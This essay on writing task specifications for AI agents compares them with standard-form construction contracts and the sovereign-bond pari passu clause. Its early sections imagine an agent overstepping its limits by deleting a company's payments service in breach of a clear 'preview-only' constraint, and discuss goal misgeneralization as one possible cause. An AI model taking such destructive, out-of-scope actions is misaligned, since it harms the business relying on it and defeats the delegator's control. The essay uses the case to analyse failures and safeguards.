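# Standardized task specifications for delegating work to AI agents

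## What a task specification contains and how delegated work goes wrong

A task specification is the written brief that a person or organization gives an AI agent for one piece of work. It sets out the result wanted, the facts and materials needed, and the limits on what the agent may do. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools that change files, accounts or other systems. Briefs range from a single sentence to many pages. Software companies and researchers have proposed templates for them, hoping that fixed headings will reduce misunderstanding. Similarly, builders, lenders and insurers have long used pre-written contracts, partly because they expect familiar wording to prevent disputes.

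Most agents combine a language model with a harness, the software around the model that supplies its context, runs its tool calls and applies permissions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in agents that write and operate software. The model proposes a command, a file edit or a call to another program, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the turn ends. Harnesses differ in how often a human must approve a step. Some settings require approval for every action, some let low-risk edits through without it, and the most permissive require none. Under the most permissive settings, a model that misreads the brief can delete something irreversibly unless the harness withholds the permission to do so.

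The delegator is the person, organization or agent that hands over a task. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that delegating involves passing on authority and responsibility as well as dividing work into parts. They list properties of a task that affect how much care the handover needs, and two of these matter a good deal here. Reversibility is how far anyone can undo the task's effects. Deleting a database has lasting effects, for example, while drafting an email does not. Verifiability is how easily someone can check the outcome.

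Suppose an engineer at a company that sells concert tickets tells an agent to "clean up the old deployments." A deployment is a running copy of a program on a server. The company has about thirty, and two of them serve customers. One is the ticket shop, and the other is a payments service, the oldest deployment, which nobody has touched for two years because it works. Nearly all the rest are preview deployments, temporary copies that colleagues open to try out a proposed change before it goes live. Most of the previews belong to proposals that the team closed weeks ago. The engineer means only those, but the agent has access to every deployment.

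### The brief written out in full

A fuller version of the same request might read like this.

| Part | Text of the brief |
|---|---|
| Goal | Delete every preview deployment whose change proposal closed more than 30 days ago, and send me a list of what you deleted. |
| Context | Preview deployments run in the area called "preview" on the test servers. Each carries the number of its change proposal, and the code repository shows when a proposal closed. The deployment called "demo" has no proposal; the sales team uses it to show the product to customers. |
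| Constraints | Change nothing outside "preview". Keep "demo". Do not delete databases or stored files, even those attached to a deployment you delete. Use only the access you already have. |
| Acceptance criteria | "Preview" contains no deployment whose proposal closed more than 30 days ago. Every other deployment still runs. The list matches the server's log of deletions. |
| Stopping rule | Stop and ask me if any deployment except "demo" lacks a proposal number, if more than 20 deployments qualify, or if a deletion fails. Stop in any case after one hour. |

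*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a task specification into goal, context and constraints, drawing on requirements engineering, the part of software work that establishes what a system must do. The goal covers the intended final state, the deliverables and the requirements for completion. Context covers the entities, inputs, environment and operating information that the agent needs. Constraints cover permitted actions, rules on access and approval, and whatever the agent must preserve.

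Other authors draw the lines elsewhere. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, count inputs separately: the data source, file or system to use is one category, and context is left with domain knowledge, jargon and implicit requirements. They also use "constraint" for any rule or threshold of execution, so they would probably file the 30-day cut-off there, where the table above treats it as part of the goal. Loweimi, Daneshvar and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering*, likewise separate inputs from context, and write a specification as a list of eight elements:

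P = ⟨G, C, I, K, L, F, V, E⟩

The letters stand for goal, context, input, constraints, the role or reasoning lens the model should adopt, output format, verification criteria, and escalation to a human. When the model can act as well as answer, they extend the list to

A = ⟨P, B, T, Π, R⟩

which adds boundaries on action (including stop rules), the available tools, a plan the agent must set out, and reporting. Loweimi and colleagues offer the notation as a way to spot missing elements in a draft, and they expect simple tasks to need only a few of them.

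An acceptance criterion is a checkable condition that the finished work must meet. Huang and colleagues include such conditions in the goal. OpenAI's *Best practices*, a guide to the company's coding agent Codex, puts them under a separate heading, "Done when", after goal, context and constraints. The separate heading is useful when the goal is loosely worded. Codex has a mode for long tasks in which, according to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the goal text serves as both the starting prompt and the completion criteria. An agent in that mode, given only the engineer's five words, could check its work only against those words.

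The stopping rule sets when the agent pauses or gives up. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public statement of how its models should behave, calls for something similar, named "scope of autonomy". The delegator and agent should share an understanding of which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must pause. OpenAI wants this scope recorded in a semi-structured form, with fields such as allowed_tools, latest_time and max_cost, so that the platform can validate and enforce it. Every scope must also include a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope.

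When the parts are separate, a grader can score the result in more than one way. Huang and colleagues score completion (the agent finished the work) apart from compliance (it kept within the limits), and count a success only when both hold. An agent that deletes every stale preview but also deletes the payments service has completed the task and failed on compliance. An agent can also send a clarification request, which is a question to the delegator before or during the work. If it then waits for the answer, it has kept within the limits but not finished the work, which is sometimes the best available outcome.

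### Ambiguous and missing information

An instruction is underspecified when it contains ambiguous information or leaves information out. "Old" in the engineer's sentence is ambiguous because it could mean created long ago, replaced by a newer version, or no longer in use. The payments service is old only in the first sense. The five-word instruction also contains nothing about stored files, so an agent could delete a deployment's files along with it without contradicting the instruction. Either problem can affect the goal, the context or the constraints.

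| Part | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Clean up the previews of closed proposals." (Stop them, archive them or delete them?) | "The previews of closed proposals are still running." (No result requested) |
| Context | "Delete the closed previews on the test server." (The company has two test servers) | "Delete previews whose proposals closed over 30 days ago." (No word on where to find the closing dates) |
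| Constraints | "Leave anything important alone." | No line about databases or stored files |

The meaning of "underspecification" also varies. Pu and colleagues use the word only when the task cannot succeed without the missing information, and call the other case semantic ambiguity. Ji and colleagues use it for any instruction that leaves the operation, the object or the scope unstated, and their examples include phrases like "the old one" that match several candidates. The broader sense is more useful for judging templates, since a heading might help with either kind of gap.

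Whether an instruction has a gap depends as much on the situation as on the wording. At a company with a single disused deployment and nothing else running, the engineer's five words would probably be enough. A missing constraint can be very hard to notice because what remains may read as a complete instruction. Pu and colleagues give the example of a request to find all users aged 18 to 34. Without the age range, it is still a valid request, but for all users. Similarly, "Delete everything in preview" is as clear as the full brief, but following it would delete the sales team's demonstration.

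When a brief leaves something out, a model fills the gap with plausible defaults rather than stopping, according to Loweimi and colleagues. These defaults are often reasonable, but they are not the user's choices. A gap-filling rule is any rule or habit that settles such points. OpenAI's *Model Spec* contains several. The model should generally assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want, and an agent unsure of the user's goals should limit the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help cleaning up an email account, including deleting old promotional messages. The approved reply offers to archive the messages instead, and to show a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any. The user had explicitly asked for deletion, so a cautious habit like this can extend to instructions that have no obvious gap.

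### Three kinds of failure

Suppose the engineer comes back from lunch and the payments service is gone. At least three different histories could lie behind this.

The engineer may have typed the five words, and the agent took "old" to mean age. Then the instructions had a gap.

Suppose instead that the engineer sent the full brief, which confined all changes to "preview", and the agent deleted the payments service anyway. In this case the agent failed to follow clear instructions, perhaps because it stopped applying that limit over a long run of commands, or because a narrow deletion failed and it tried a broader one.

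The remaining history starts in training, before anyone wrote a brief. The unused deployments in every practice task might also have been the oldest, so a system could learn to remove the oldest ones and score perfectly. At the ticket company, age no longer indicates disuse, but the system still removes the oldest deployments. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it in new situations. It is distinct from what Tomašev and colleagues call reward misspecification, where the designers give the system an imperfect or incomplete objective. In the invented case, the training objective could have been faultless but the practice tasks too similar.

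The damage is the same in each case, so an investigator would need the brief and the agent's log to tell a gap in the brief from a breach of it. Telling a lapse from a misgeneralized goal is harder, because either can produce a single deletion that violates a clear instruction. The investigator would need to run repeated trials, varying age and disuse independently, to find out whether the agent slipped once or consistently uses age to decide what to delete.

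OpenAI's *Model Spec* sorts the risks differently, putting misunderstanding the task (the user asks for a tidy desktop and the assistant deletes all the files) in the same category as misalignment and listing execution errors separately. That grouping suits a document about model behaviour, but for judging templates, misunderstandings need their own category because they are the failures that better wording can most plausibly prevent.

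An engineer can fill a gap in a specification by adding text, such as a line about databases, but only if they know the databases exist and think to mention them. Loweimi and colleagues observe that knowing which blanks matter is itself a form of expertise. A "Constraints" heading may remind someone with that expertise what to include, but it can do little for someone without it.

If an agent has ignored a clear instruction, repeating it might help, but enforcing it outside the model seems more effective. A harness can turn "change nothing outside preview" into a permission that blocks commands affecting anything else, whether or not the model follows the instruction. A reviewer can also check the log against the instruction afterwards.

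An agent receives a brief after training, so the brief can't change what the agent has already learned. At most, it could reduce the number of situations in which the learned goal differs from the intended one. For example, if the engineer lists the deployments by name, the agent doesn't need to select them by age, as long as it keeps to the list.

### Templates, standard forms and two sources of benefit

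Without its right-hand column, the engineer's full brief is a template, a document with fixed headings or fields that people reuse to write a specification for each new task. A standing instruction file, such as the AGENTS.md files that Codex loads automatically, differs from a template because it holds finished text that an agent reads at the start of every task in a project. Spec-driven development is a related way of working in which people review a specification, a plan and a task list before an agent writes any code.

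A standard form is a template that many parties share, so that its wording acquires a known meaning. Patterson (2010), in *Standardization of Standard-Form Contracts*, makes the same distinction between private and shared forms in commerce. A seller standardizes its contracts when it uses its own form for all its sales. Sellers add a second layer of standardization when many of them adopt the same contract, often through a trade association.

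In law, a standard form contract is a pre-written contract that the parties adopt mostly unchanged, adding details such as names, prices and dates. UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental body that works to harmonize private law, defines standard terms as provisions "prepared in advance for general and repeated use by one party" and used without negotiation. TransLex, a collection of principles of transnational commercial law, extends the definition to terms that a third party has drafted, such as the forms that trade bodies publish.

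Such a form might work because its content is good or because many people use it. *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting* (Kahan and Klausner, 1996) makes this distinction for contract terms, separating a term's inherent quality, which doesn't depend on who else uses it, from the value it gains through common use. Past use brings what the paper calls learning benefits: fewer drafting errors, less drafting work, court rulings on what the term means, and investors who already know it. Future use brings network benefits, such as a supply of lawyers who understand the term and further rulings while the contract is still running.

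The same distinction between content and standardization applies to briefs for agents. If the heading "Constraints" prompts the engineer to mention the databases, the brief is better because of its content, and it would be just as good if no other company used that template. Standardization has different benefits. A reviewer reading a fiftieth brief knows where to find the stopping rule, and a harness can read the time limit from a field that is always in the same place. When one company loses its files, whoever maintains the shared form can add a line that protects all the other companies using it.

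Of the benefits of standardization, familiar meaning seems the least certain to carry over from contracts to task specifications for AI agents. Contract wording gets much of its settled meaning from court rulings. No court decides how a language model interprets "clean up", and Loweimi and colleagues warn that the same prompt may lead to different behaviour under another model, provider or tool environment. This is partly why they prefer principles to fixed templates, which can become outdated when models change.

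Standardization also has drawbacks. Kahan and Klausner describe how a poor term can stay in general use, whether it was once good and became obsolete, was poor from the start, or suits most firms but is wrong for the rest. *Modularity in Contracts*, a law review article on boilerplate, treats all legal communication as a trade-off between saying a great deal to a few readers and saying less, more formally, to many. The engineer's note about the sales team's demonstration copy is the first kind of communication. No shared form would contain it, and a form with no space for local facts could make it easier to leave out.

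If the comparison with contracts holds, standard briefs would reduce misunderstanding and agents' pursuit of wrong goals, much as standard contracts supposedly reduce disputes. Testing this against a form with a track record, whether in construction, sovereign bonds, hospital wards or software, requires asking whether the benefit came from the form's wording or from everyone using the same wording. It also requires asking whether the remaining failures came from gaps in the instructions or from people not following clear ones.

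## Construction contracts: do standard forms reduce disputes?

Builders have used standard forms since the nineteenth century, and the people who publish and recommend these forms often say they prevent disputes. Construction is a good place to test that claim because researchers have asked users of several forms how the forms work in practice. However, the researchers mostly collected opinions and rarely counted disputes.

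### What a form fixes and what the parties fill in

Four families of forms come up repeatedly in this research. Each has fixed general conditions and a separate place for project details.

| Form | Publisher | Where the parties add details |
|---|---|---|
| JCT | Joint Contracts Tribunal, a body made up of UK construction organizations | Contract Particulars |
| FIDIC | International Federation of Consulting Engineers | Particular Conditions |
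| NEC (New Engineering Contract) | Institution of Civil Engineers, London | Contract Data |
| Australian Standards (AS) | Standards Australia | Annexure |

The general conditions mostly allocate risk and set procedures. They settle who pays if the ground turns out to be solid rock, when a late contractor gets more time, how to price a change and who decides disputes. The parties fill in the usual details and attach drawings and specifications that describe what to build. In task-specification terms, a construction form supplies many of the constraints but leaves most of the goal and context to the people on the project.

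The documents attached to a standard form cause many problems. The *Civil Engineering Market Study* (2026) by the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, examined public road and rail building. It found that public bodies often describe the work incompletely, and that the later changes add cost and delay. Better general conditions in the standard form would not fix an incomplete description of the work.

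Standard forms can word the same risk quite differently. For bad weather, FIDIC's 1999 form refers to "exceptionally adverse climatic conditions", while NEC refers to weather that occurs on average less than once in ten years. Anyone with weather records can check the NEC test, but people can argue at length about what is exceptional. *A Comparison of the Suitability of FIDIC and NEC Conditions of Contract*, by Besaiso, Wright and colleagues, uses this example to argue that NEC is clearer. NEC's drafters also kept sentences to 40 words and avoided legal vocabulary so that a site manager could follow the wording. Critics object that they discarded phrases whose meaning courts had settled over generations.

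### NEC's early-warning procedure

NEC also has a procedure for problems that arise during the work, which is the closest equivalent in these forms to an agent's clarification request. *Early Warnings and Liability for Not Notifying* (2021), a bulletin from CECA, a British contractors' association, gives the example of a client whose design is going to be late. Under NEC4, the current edition, the procedure would run roughly like this.

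A project manager, who acts for the client, must notify the contractor on learning of a delay, and the contractor has the same duty to the project manager. According to NEC, the duty covers any matter that could raise the price, delay completion or a key date, or impair the performance of the finished works. The notice must be in a form that people can read, copy and record, and it must be separate from other messages. Campbell and Gerrard (2025), in *Early warnings, an introduction*, advise against spoken warnings because they leave no record, and note that a warning is too late once the matter has happened. If a supplier went bankrupt last week, warning of the bankruptcy is pointless, but the search for a new supplier could still cause delay and would deserve a notice.

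The project manager then enters the late design in the early warning register. The contract specifies only two columns, one for the risk and one for the action that will avoid or reduce it. The project manager must produce the first register within one week of the starting date and hold the first meeting within two weeks. Later meetings follow the interval the client sets in the Contract Data, but either side can call one sooner.

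Attendees at the meeting must make and consider proposals. For example, the contractor might explain which drawings it needs first, which would give the client time to finish the rest. The attendees also agree who will do what and review earlier actions, and the project manager issues a revised register within a week.

A contractor who fails to give a required warning can lose money. When something goes wrong that is the client's risk, NEC calls it a compensation event, and the contractor can claim for its effects. If the contractor should have given a warning and did not, the project manager assesses the claim as though the warning had arrived on time. In CECA's example, the contractor quotes £60,000. If a timely warning would have let the project manager avoid half the cost, the contractor gets £30,000, and if it would have avoided the whole cost, the contractor gets nothing. If a warning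 would have made no difference, the contractor gets the full £60,000. Where payment depends on the contractor's actual costs, the project manager can also refuse costs that arose from the failure to warn. A project manager who fails to warn faces no equivalent penalty, although the client will probably pay more in the end.

The value of this procedure seems to lie in its content, because two companies could copy it into their own contract and get most of the benefit even if nobody else had ever used it.

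### How seldom the parties leave a form alone

Contract wording acquires a known meaning only if people keep using the same words, and in Australia they seldom do. For *Standard Forms of Contract in the Australian Construction Industry*, Sharkey, Bell and colleagues (2014) ran a web survey for Melbourne Law School between December 2013 and February 2014, and then interviewed 47 people. The 295 survey respondents, about half of them lawyers, could each describe up to three projects. They reported on 379 in all, though several respondents may have described the same project. The researchers estimate that the invitation reached 2,000 to 3,000 people, which implies a response rate of 10 to 15%.

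Of the 377 contracts for which respondents answered the question, 255 (68%) started from a standard form. Respondents also said whether the parties had amended the general conditions for 243 of these, and in 84% of cases they had. So the share of all contracts that used a standard form as published was about

0.68 × 0.16 ≈ 0.11

or one contract in nine. The answer is missing for a dozen contracts, and depending on how those fell, the share could be anywhere from 10 to 14%.

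A form counted as amended if even one clause was changed, so the 84% doesn't measure how much the parties changed. The interviews suggest they changed a lot. Several interviewees said the amendments they saw were typically longer than the general conditions, and one project manager had seen an unamended Australian Standard twice in 30 years. Where the parties had amended a form, they most often changed the clauses on extensions of time (76%), damages for delay (71%) and site conditions (68%), all of which help determine who bears the loss when a project runs into trouble. Respondents rated the need to shift risk to another party as the main reason for amending.

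The most important reason for starting from a standard form was familiarity, which scored 4.21 out of 5, against 3.75 for the next reason. Familiarity may also explain why AS4300 and AS2124 were the most-used and third-most-used forms, although Standards Australia had published successors years earlier and intended to withdraw both. This looks like the persistence of outdated terms that Kahan and Klausner describe. The familiar text may not be the published one. An architect told Sharkey and colleagues that most large institutions have a heavily amended AS2124 or AS4000 that their project managers have used for years. Because such a version is familiar inside one institution but new to each contractor that signs it, it is closer, in Patterson's terms, to one company's own form than to a shared one.

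British practice seems similar. National Highways, which runs England's major roads, told the CMA that "there is no such thing as an unamended NEC contract". Users of NEC add their own terms as "Z clauses", and six large contractors told the CMA how many their contracts with public authorities contained on average. For the main types of NEC contract, the averages ranged from 22 to 101 on roads and from 31 to 210 on railways. Some of these clauses cover matters like confidentiality or site security and don't reallocate risk.

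### More understanding and more disputes

Sharkey and colleagues also asked what effect amending the form had, compared with using it unamended. On average, respondents thought that amendments had increased understanding between the parties and efficiency in running the project, but also the need for legal advice, the final cost and the number of disputes. They reported the largest increase in understanding and the smallest in disputes.

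Averaging the answers of people with very different views could partly explain why better understanding appeared alongside more disputes. The standard deviations were wide, between 1.0 and 1.2 on a five-point scale, so the small average increase in disputes probably includes a good many respondents who saw no change or a decrease. The lawyers who draft amendments may also have rated understanding more highly than the contractors who receive them.

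Both effects could also occur on the same project. A clause that makes the contractor pay for unexpected rock might be clear to everyone who signed it, but a contractor that hits rock and faces a large loss has a strong reason to look for a claim elsewhere in the contract. Two of the people Besaiso and colleagues interviewed in Palestine said that contractors keep making claims even when the allocation of risk is clear. Clearer wording would do little to change the "claim-hunting culture" that another interviewee described, in which contractors bid at bare cost and rely on claims for their profit.

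Alternatively, the people who negotiate an amendment may understand it while the people on the building site don't, because the negotiators often hand the contract to a different team. In a 2026 article for Solicitors Journal, a contractor's in-house lawyer argues that the parties follow the process they already know, whatever the amendments say. If so, an amendment could improve understanding during negotiations and still cause a breach months later. The Melbourne survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and since it asked for impressions, it can't establish that disputes increased.

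### The argument over amendments

Anthony Armitage, who wrote that article, has campaigned against amendments for some years. His *JCT building contracts* (2024) describes reviewing a schedule of amendments about 100 pages long, roughly the length of the contract it changed. It took a full day to work out what the two documents meant together. Many changes were cosmetic, but a few clauses deep in the schedule moved significant risks to the contractor. One contractor told the Melbourne researchers that it had offered clients a lower price if they would sign an unamended Australian Standard.

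Lawyers who draft amendments reply that a form that doesn't match the deal also causes disputes. Some of the lawyers and contract administrators in the Melbourne interviews thought it more efficient to spend time adapting the form at the start. Industry groups negotiate many of the published forms, and according to Sharkey and colleagues, almost all contain anomalies and ambiguities that tend to remain until a court ruling forces a change. The forms also go out of date. Parties had added clauses on Australia's goods and services tax to 60% of the amended forms, because the main forms had not changed substantially for well over a decade.

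An example from Gaza shows how hard it can be to say which side is right. FIDIC's form includes a force majeure clause, which excuses the parties from some obligations after events such as war. Some local employers delete the clause because war and unrest have become normal there. They have a point, since the drafters presumably had more peaceful places in mind. But deleting it leaves the contractor to bear the cost of events that neither party controls, and Besaiso and colleagues expect this to raise prices and cause more disputes.

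People's opinions on this tend to match their interests. In a 2001 survey in Western Australia, which the Melbourne report summarizes, 86% of contractors but only 43% of clients thought that changes to the allocation of risk were likely to lead to claims. Armitage works for a contractor, and many of the lawyers on the other side earn fees from amendments.

Armitage distinguishes free-standing additions from edits inside existing clauses, and both sides could probably accept that distinction. A free-standing addition leaves the standard text intact, so a reader who knows the form only has to read what is new. Edits inside existing clauses are harder because the reader has to reconstruct the combined text and check what else it affects. A new clause about a recent tax therefore does little harm, while a few words inserted into the definition of delay could do a lot. The note in the engineer's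 brief about the sales team's "demo" deployment is a free-standing addition that does little harm.

The CMA has recommended what Osborne Clarke's *Regulated public procurement* calls a "zero-based review" of Z clauses, which presumably means that authorities would have to justify each one from scratch. Armitage similarly proposes that negotiations start from the unamended form, with the client's lawyer explaining every change.

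### What interviews and court cases can show

A more direct claim that a standard form reduces disputes comes from its publisher, NEC. Its article *Research finds NEC reduces infrastructure disputes* publicized a 2016 master's dissertation from Kingston University, based on interviews with 12 senior construction professionals. They reported fewer formal disputes under NEC than under other forms. Some added that small disagreements might be more frequent, because the procedures bring problems into the open early. The interviewees also said many people still wrongly believe the form requires a contractor to give an early warning before it can claim for a compensation event. They worried less about aggressive amendments than about well-meant ones worded so poorly that nobody could tell who had to do what.

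Twelve experienced interviewees can explain convincingly how a procedure helps, but their accounts can't establish a dispute rate. The projects they recalled differed in many ways besides the contract. Clients who choose NEC may be more cooperative to begin with, or may spend more on staff, which the interviewees said NEC requires. The publisher also had an obvious interest in the result.

Besaiso and colleagues also interviewed 12 professionals for an average of 85 minutes each. All thought FIDIC was not clear enough. One recalled the parties arguing for a year over whether an "insurrection" counted as force majeure. Several objected to tests that depend on what an "experienced contractor" could have foreseen, because an old company may have new staff. The researchers conclude that standard forms can "minimise" disputes but not eradicate them, and that NEC appears better at this than FIDIC.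 But they chose interviewees for their knowledge of FIDIC and did not expect them to know NEC, so the case for NEC rests mainly on the researchers' own reading of the two forms.

The interviews are more informative about NEC's procedure of agreeing the price of a change before the work begins. Most of the interviewees said that this usually avoids disputes. They were speaking from experience, because it is already common practice in Palestine on FIDIC contracts. The benefit, if it is real, therefore comes from the practice itself rather than the choice of form.

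The Kingston and Palestine studies both compare one standard form with another, as did an earlier study by Fenn and colleagues in 1997. According to Besaiso and colleagues, the 1997 study concluded that some forms may cause more disputes than others. Because all the contracts compared are standard forms, these studies can offer evidence about how a form's content affects disputes, but not about whether using a standard form reduces them.

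*Role of Standard Contracts in Mitigating Disputes in Construction* (2022) comes closer, because it covers both standard and custom contracts. It analyses ten legal cases, nearly all Australian, and finds that time and cost overruns were the most common cause of dispute. It concludes that standard forms help to mitigate disputes when the parties manage them as agreed. But every contract in the sample had already led to a dispute. In an industry where two-thirds of contracts use standard forms, we would expect about seven in ten disputed contracts to use them even if the forms had no effect on disputes. Estimating dispute rates would also require data on contracts that never reached court.

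*What Causes Construction Litigation?*, from the law firm Hamshaw, has a much larger sample but the same limitation. A partner at the firm read 927 judgments that England's specialist construction court gave between 2004 and 2014. Errors in drafting contracts or entering into them lay behind almost half of the hearings. This is good evidence that defective documents cause litigation, although the firm sells contract drafting. The paper doesn't report how many of the defective documents were standard forms.

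Other disputes arise because someone did not follow a procedure, or because the parties disagree about whether they did. BCLP's *NEC, adjudication and natural justice* (2026) describes a dispute on an NEC project for a hospital trust that led to a 2026 English court case. The parties had disagreed about which compensation event applied, whether the contractor had notified it on time, and which version of the work programme to use in measuring the delay. Besaiso and colleagues believe that the users of contracts cause more disputes than the contracts do, but they admit that the two causes are hard to separate, because a clause may look unclear either because it is badly written or because its reader does not know enough to follow it. None of these studies counts how many disputes came from gaps in the document and how many from people not following it.

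### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare how often disputes or lawsuits arise on projects that use a standard form and on similar projects that don't. The closest evidence is weak. NBS, which surveyed the UK industry, found no evidence that custom contracts avoid disputes, and Armitage has seen no evidence that amended JCT contracts lead to fewer disputes than unamended ones. But neither cites evidence that custom or amended contracts lead to more disputes. King's College London collects figures on adjudication, a fast procedure in which an independent person decides a construction dispute, usually within 28 days. According to Michelmores' *Tracing trends and guiding reform*, King's 2024 report put referrals at 2,264, up from 2,078 the year before. Without the number of contracts in force or a breakdown by form, this increase can't show whether standard forms reduce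 disputes.

Even with the right data, a simple comparison of dispute rates would mislead. In the Melbourne survey, nearly all contracts worth less than A$100,000 used a standard form, against 28% of those above A$500 million. Very large projects probably produce more disputes under any contract, because they last longer and more can go wrong. Standard forms would therefore look better than they are. Amendments would look worse than they are, because the parties had amended 54% of the form-based contracts worth between A$100,000 and A$1 million, and every one above A$500 million. A fair test would have to match projects by size and type of work, and count small disagreements as well as formal disputes.

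Until someone does this, the claim that standard forms reduce disputes is plausible but unproven. The narrower claim that certain procedures help when people follow them has somewhat better support, though only from interviews. The clearest examples are warning the other side early and agreeing a price before starting, neither of which requires the rest of the industry to use the same document.

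## The pari passu clause: how standard wording can fail

Builders usually amend standard forms, but lawyers who draft sovereign bonds, the tradable debts of national governments, copied the pari passu clause from bond to bond for decades without agreeing on what it meant. Most kept copying it even after a court interpreted it in a way that alarmed much of the market.

Pari passu is Latin for "in equal step". In a typical version of the clause, a government promises that its notes "rank, and will rank, pari passu in right of payment" with its other unsecured foreign debt. Bradley, Cox and Gulati (2010), in *The Market Reaction to Legal Shocks and Their Antidotes*, examined more than 300 bond offerings and found some version of the clause in every one, often on the cover page. When a company fails and a liquidator sells its assets, the clause means creditors of equal rank share the proceeds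 in proportion to their claims. But nobody can liquidate a country, and in the 1990s even leading commentators were unsure what the clause did in a government's bonds.

### Two readings of one promise

On the narrower reading, the clause only bars the government from ranking other unsecured creditors legally ahead of the bondholders. The government may still pay some creditors and not others, and those left unpaid can sue. On the broader reading, known as ratable payment, a government that pays one creditor must also pay every other creditor of equal rank in proportion.

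Suppose a government defaults and then persuades most of its creditors to swap their old bonds for new ones worth less. The new bonds have a face value of $900 million, and $45 million of interest on them is due today. A few creditors, called holdouts, refuse the swap. Their old bonds make the whole debt payable after a default, so $130 million of principal and interest is due to them immediately.

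| Reading | New bondholders receive | Holdouts receive | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal rank only | $45m | Nothing yet | $45m |
| Each payment shared in proportion to total claims | $39.3m | $5.7m | $45m |
| Everyone paid the same percentage of what is due | $45m | $130m | $175m |

The middle row divides the $45 million between claims of $900 million and $130 million. The last row uses a different formula:

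payment to holdouts = (paid on new bonds ÷ due on new bonds) × due to holdouts

A government that pays all the interest on its new bonds must therefore pay the holdouts in full. If it had only $45 million, it could pay everyone about 26% of what was due, which would give the new bondholders $11.6 million and put the government in default again.

### Peru and Argentina

Elliott Associates, a hedge fund, bought unpaid Peruvian debt for about $11 million and refused to join the restructuring that most other creditors had accepted. It won a judgment in New York but struggled to find Peruvian assets to seize. According to The Hedge Fund Journal's *Sovereign default more business opportunities*, Peru had about $80 million of interest due on its restructured bonds in early October 2000 and planned to pay it through Euroclear, a clearing house in Brussels. Elliott asked a Brussels court to block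 the payment. The court refused, but on 26 September the appeal court granted the order without hearing from Peru. In the translation in Arnold & Porter's *Pari passu means what now* (2006), the judges reasoned that Peru should reduce its debt to all creditors in proportion to their claims. This reading resembles the middle row of the table.

Peru faced default on bonds worth more than $3.8 billion, so it settled with Elliott for $56.3 million, about five times what the fund had paid. Peru could then resume paying its other creditors, but it never got to argue against the ruling in Brussels. Holdouts who sued governments had mostly been a nuisance until then, as Bradley and colleagues describe it, but now every other government with a similar clause in its bonds had reason to worry.

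Argentina's case was much larger. The country defaulted on over $80 billion in 2001 and later exchanged more than 90% of that debt for new bonds worth about a third of the original face value, according to ASIL's *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Certiorari and Affirms Discovery in Bondholder Litigation*. NML Capital, a fund that specialized in distressed debt, was among the creditors that refused the exchange, and its bonds had a two-sentence pari passu clause. In 2012, a federal appeals court in New York read the first sentence as a ban on issuing higher-ranking debt and the second, about "payment obligations", as a ban on paying other bonds without also paying the ones with the clause (*The Vultures vs. The Delinquent Sovereign*, 2017).

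The following year, in *NML Capital, Ltd. v. Republic of Argentina* (2013), the Second Circuit approved the payment formula in the last row of the table. If Argentina paid its restructured bondholders everything due on a given date, it also had to pay the plaintiffs the full amount it owed them, roughly $1.33 billion. The orders also covered the trustee bank and the clearing systems that passed along Argentina's payments. After the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2014, creditors who had already accepted large losses could not receive their interest unless Argentina also paid the holdouts. Argentina refused, and by the end of July it was in default again. It settled with the main holdouts in 2016.

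The Argentine dispute involved both a gap in the document and a refusal to follow a clear instruction. Argentina had plainly promised to repay the money, but then passed a law against doing so and told the judges through its lawyer that it "would not voluntarily obey" their orders. The ambiguous clause mattered because it gave creditors a way to enforce the clear promise.

The ruling also did not settle what the clause means in general. The Second Circuit stressed that it was interpreting one clause in light of Argentina's "extraordinary behavior", and that a government does not breach such a clause every time it pays one creditor and not another. After two major cases, a government with slightly different wording still could not be sure of its legal position, even though court rulings are supposed to give standard wording a known meaning.

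### Fourteen years without a rewrite

Lawyers changed the clause less often after the Brussels ruling, when one might have expected them to clarify it. Bradley and colleagues compared successive bonds from each country to see how often the wording changed. Combining their figures for public and private offerings gives 19 changes in 93 bonds (about 20%) between 1986 and 2000, 11 in 88 between 2001 and 2003, and 7 in 96 (about 7%) between 2004 and 2007.

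Governments may have paid for this delay. In the three years after the ruling, the gap between the interest on a sample of 312 bonds from 40 countries and the interest on US Treasury bonds was 0.63 percentage points wider than before, after adjusting for credit ratings. On a $1 billion bond, that would cost $6.3 million a year. However, the ruling probably doesn't explain all of the increase, because averages for whole years also reflect other events, including Argentina's default.

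Meanwhile, officials and lawyers tried to limit the ruling's effect without changing the clause's wording. The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve filed briefs against the Brussels reading in a New York case, Belgium passed a law that made the tactic harder to use there, and a group of British lawyers published a report rejecting that reading.

### Why poor wording survives

The usual theory of why standard wording persists starts from the learning and network benefits that Kahan and Klausner describe. Giving these up is a cost of changing a clause, on top of the switching costs of drafting new wording and explaining it to clients and investors. A borrower acting alone would change a clause only if

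Q > L + N + S

where Q is the gain from better wording, L and N are the learning and network benefits it would lose, and S is the switching cost.

Suppose Q is 5, L and S are 1 each, and N is 4. A borrower that switches alone gains 5 and loses 6, so it keeps the old clause. If all borrowers switched together, the network would move with them, so N would fall to almost nothing and each would gain about 3. Borrowers can therefore all prefer the new wording and still not want to switch first. They also have little incentive to write it, because others can copy the result for free. Ben-Shahar (2005), in *Boilerplate*, compares this problem to the underproduction of public goods.

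This theory only partly fits the pari passu clause. Lawyers couldn't explain the clause's purpose, so they can hardly have learned much from using it for so long, and its wording already varied from country to country. Bradley and colleagues point out that a footnote rejecting the Brussels reading might have solved the problem. Switching costs can't have been prohibitive either, because lawyers were already revising the same contracts. In 2003 they began adding collective action clauses, which let a large majority of bondholders, usually 75%, accept new payment terms on behalf of all. Almost no bonds issued under New York law had contained one before, but within a year or two more than 90% of new issues did. Many of those contracts still had the old pari passu clause.

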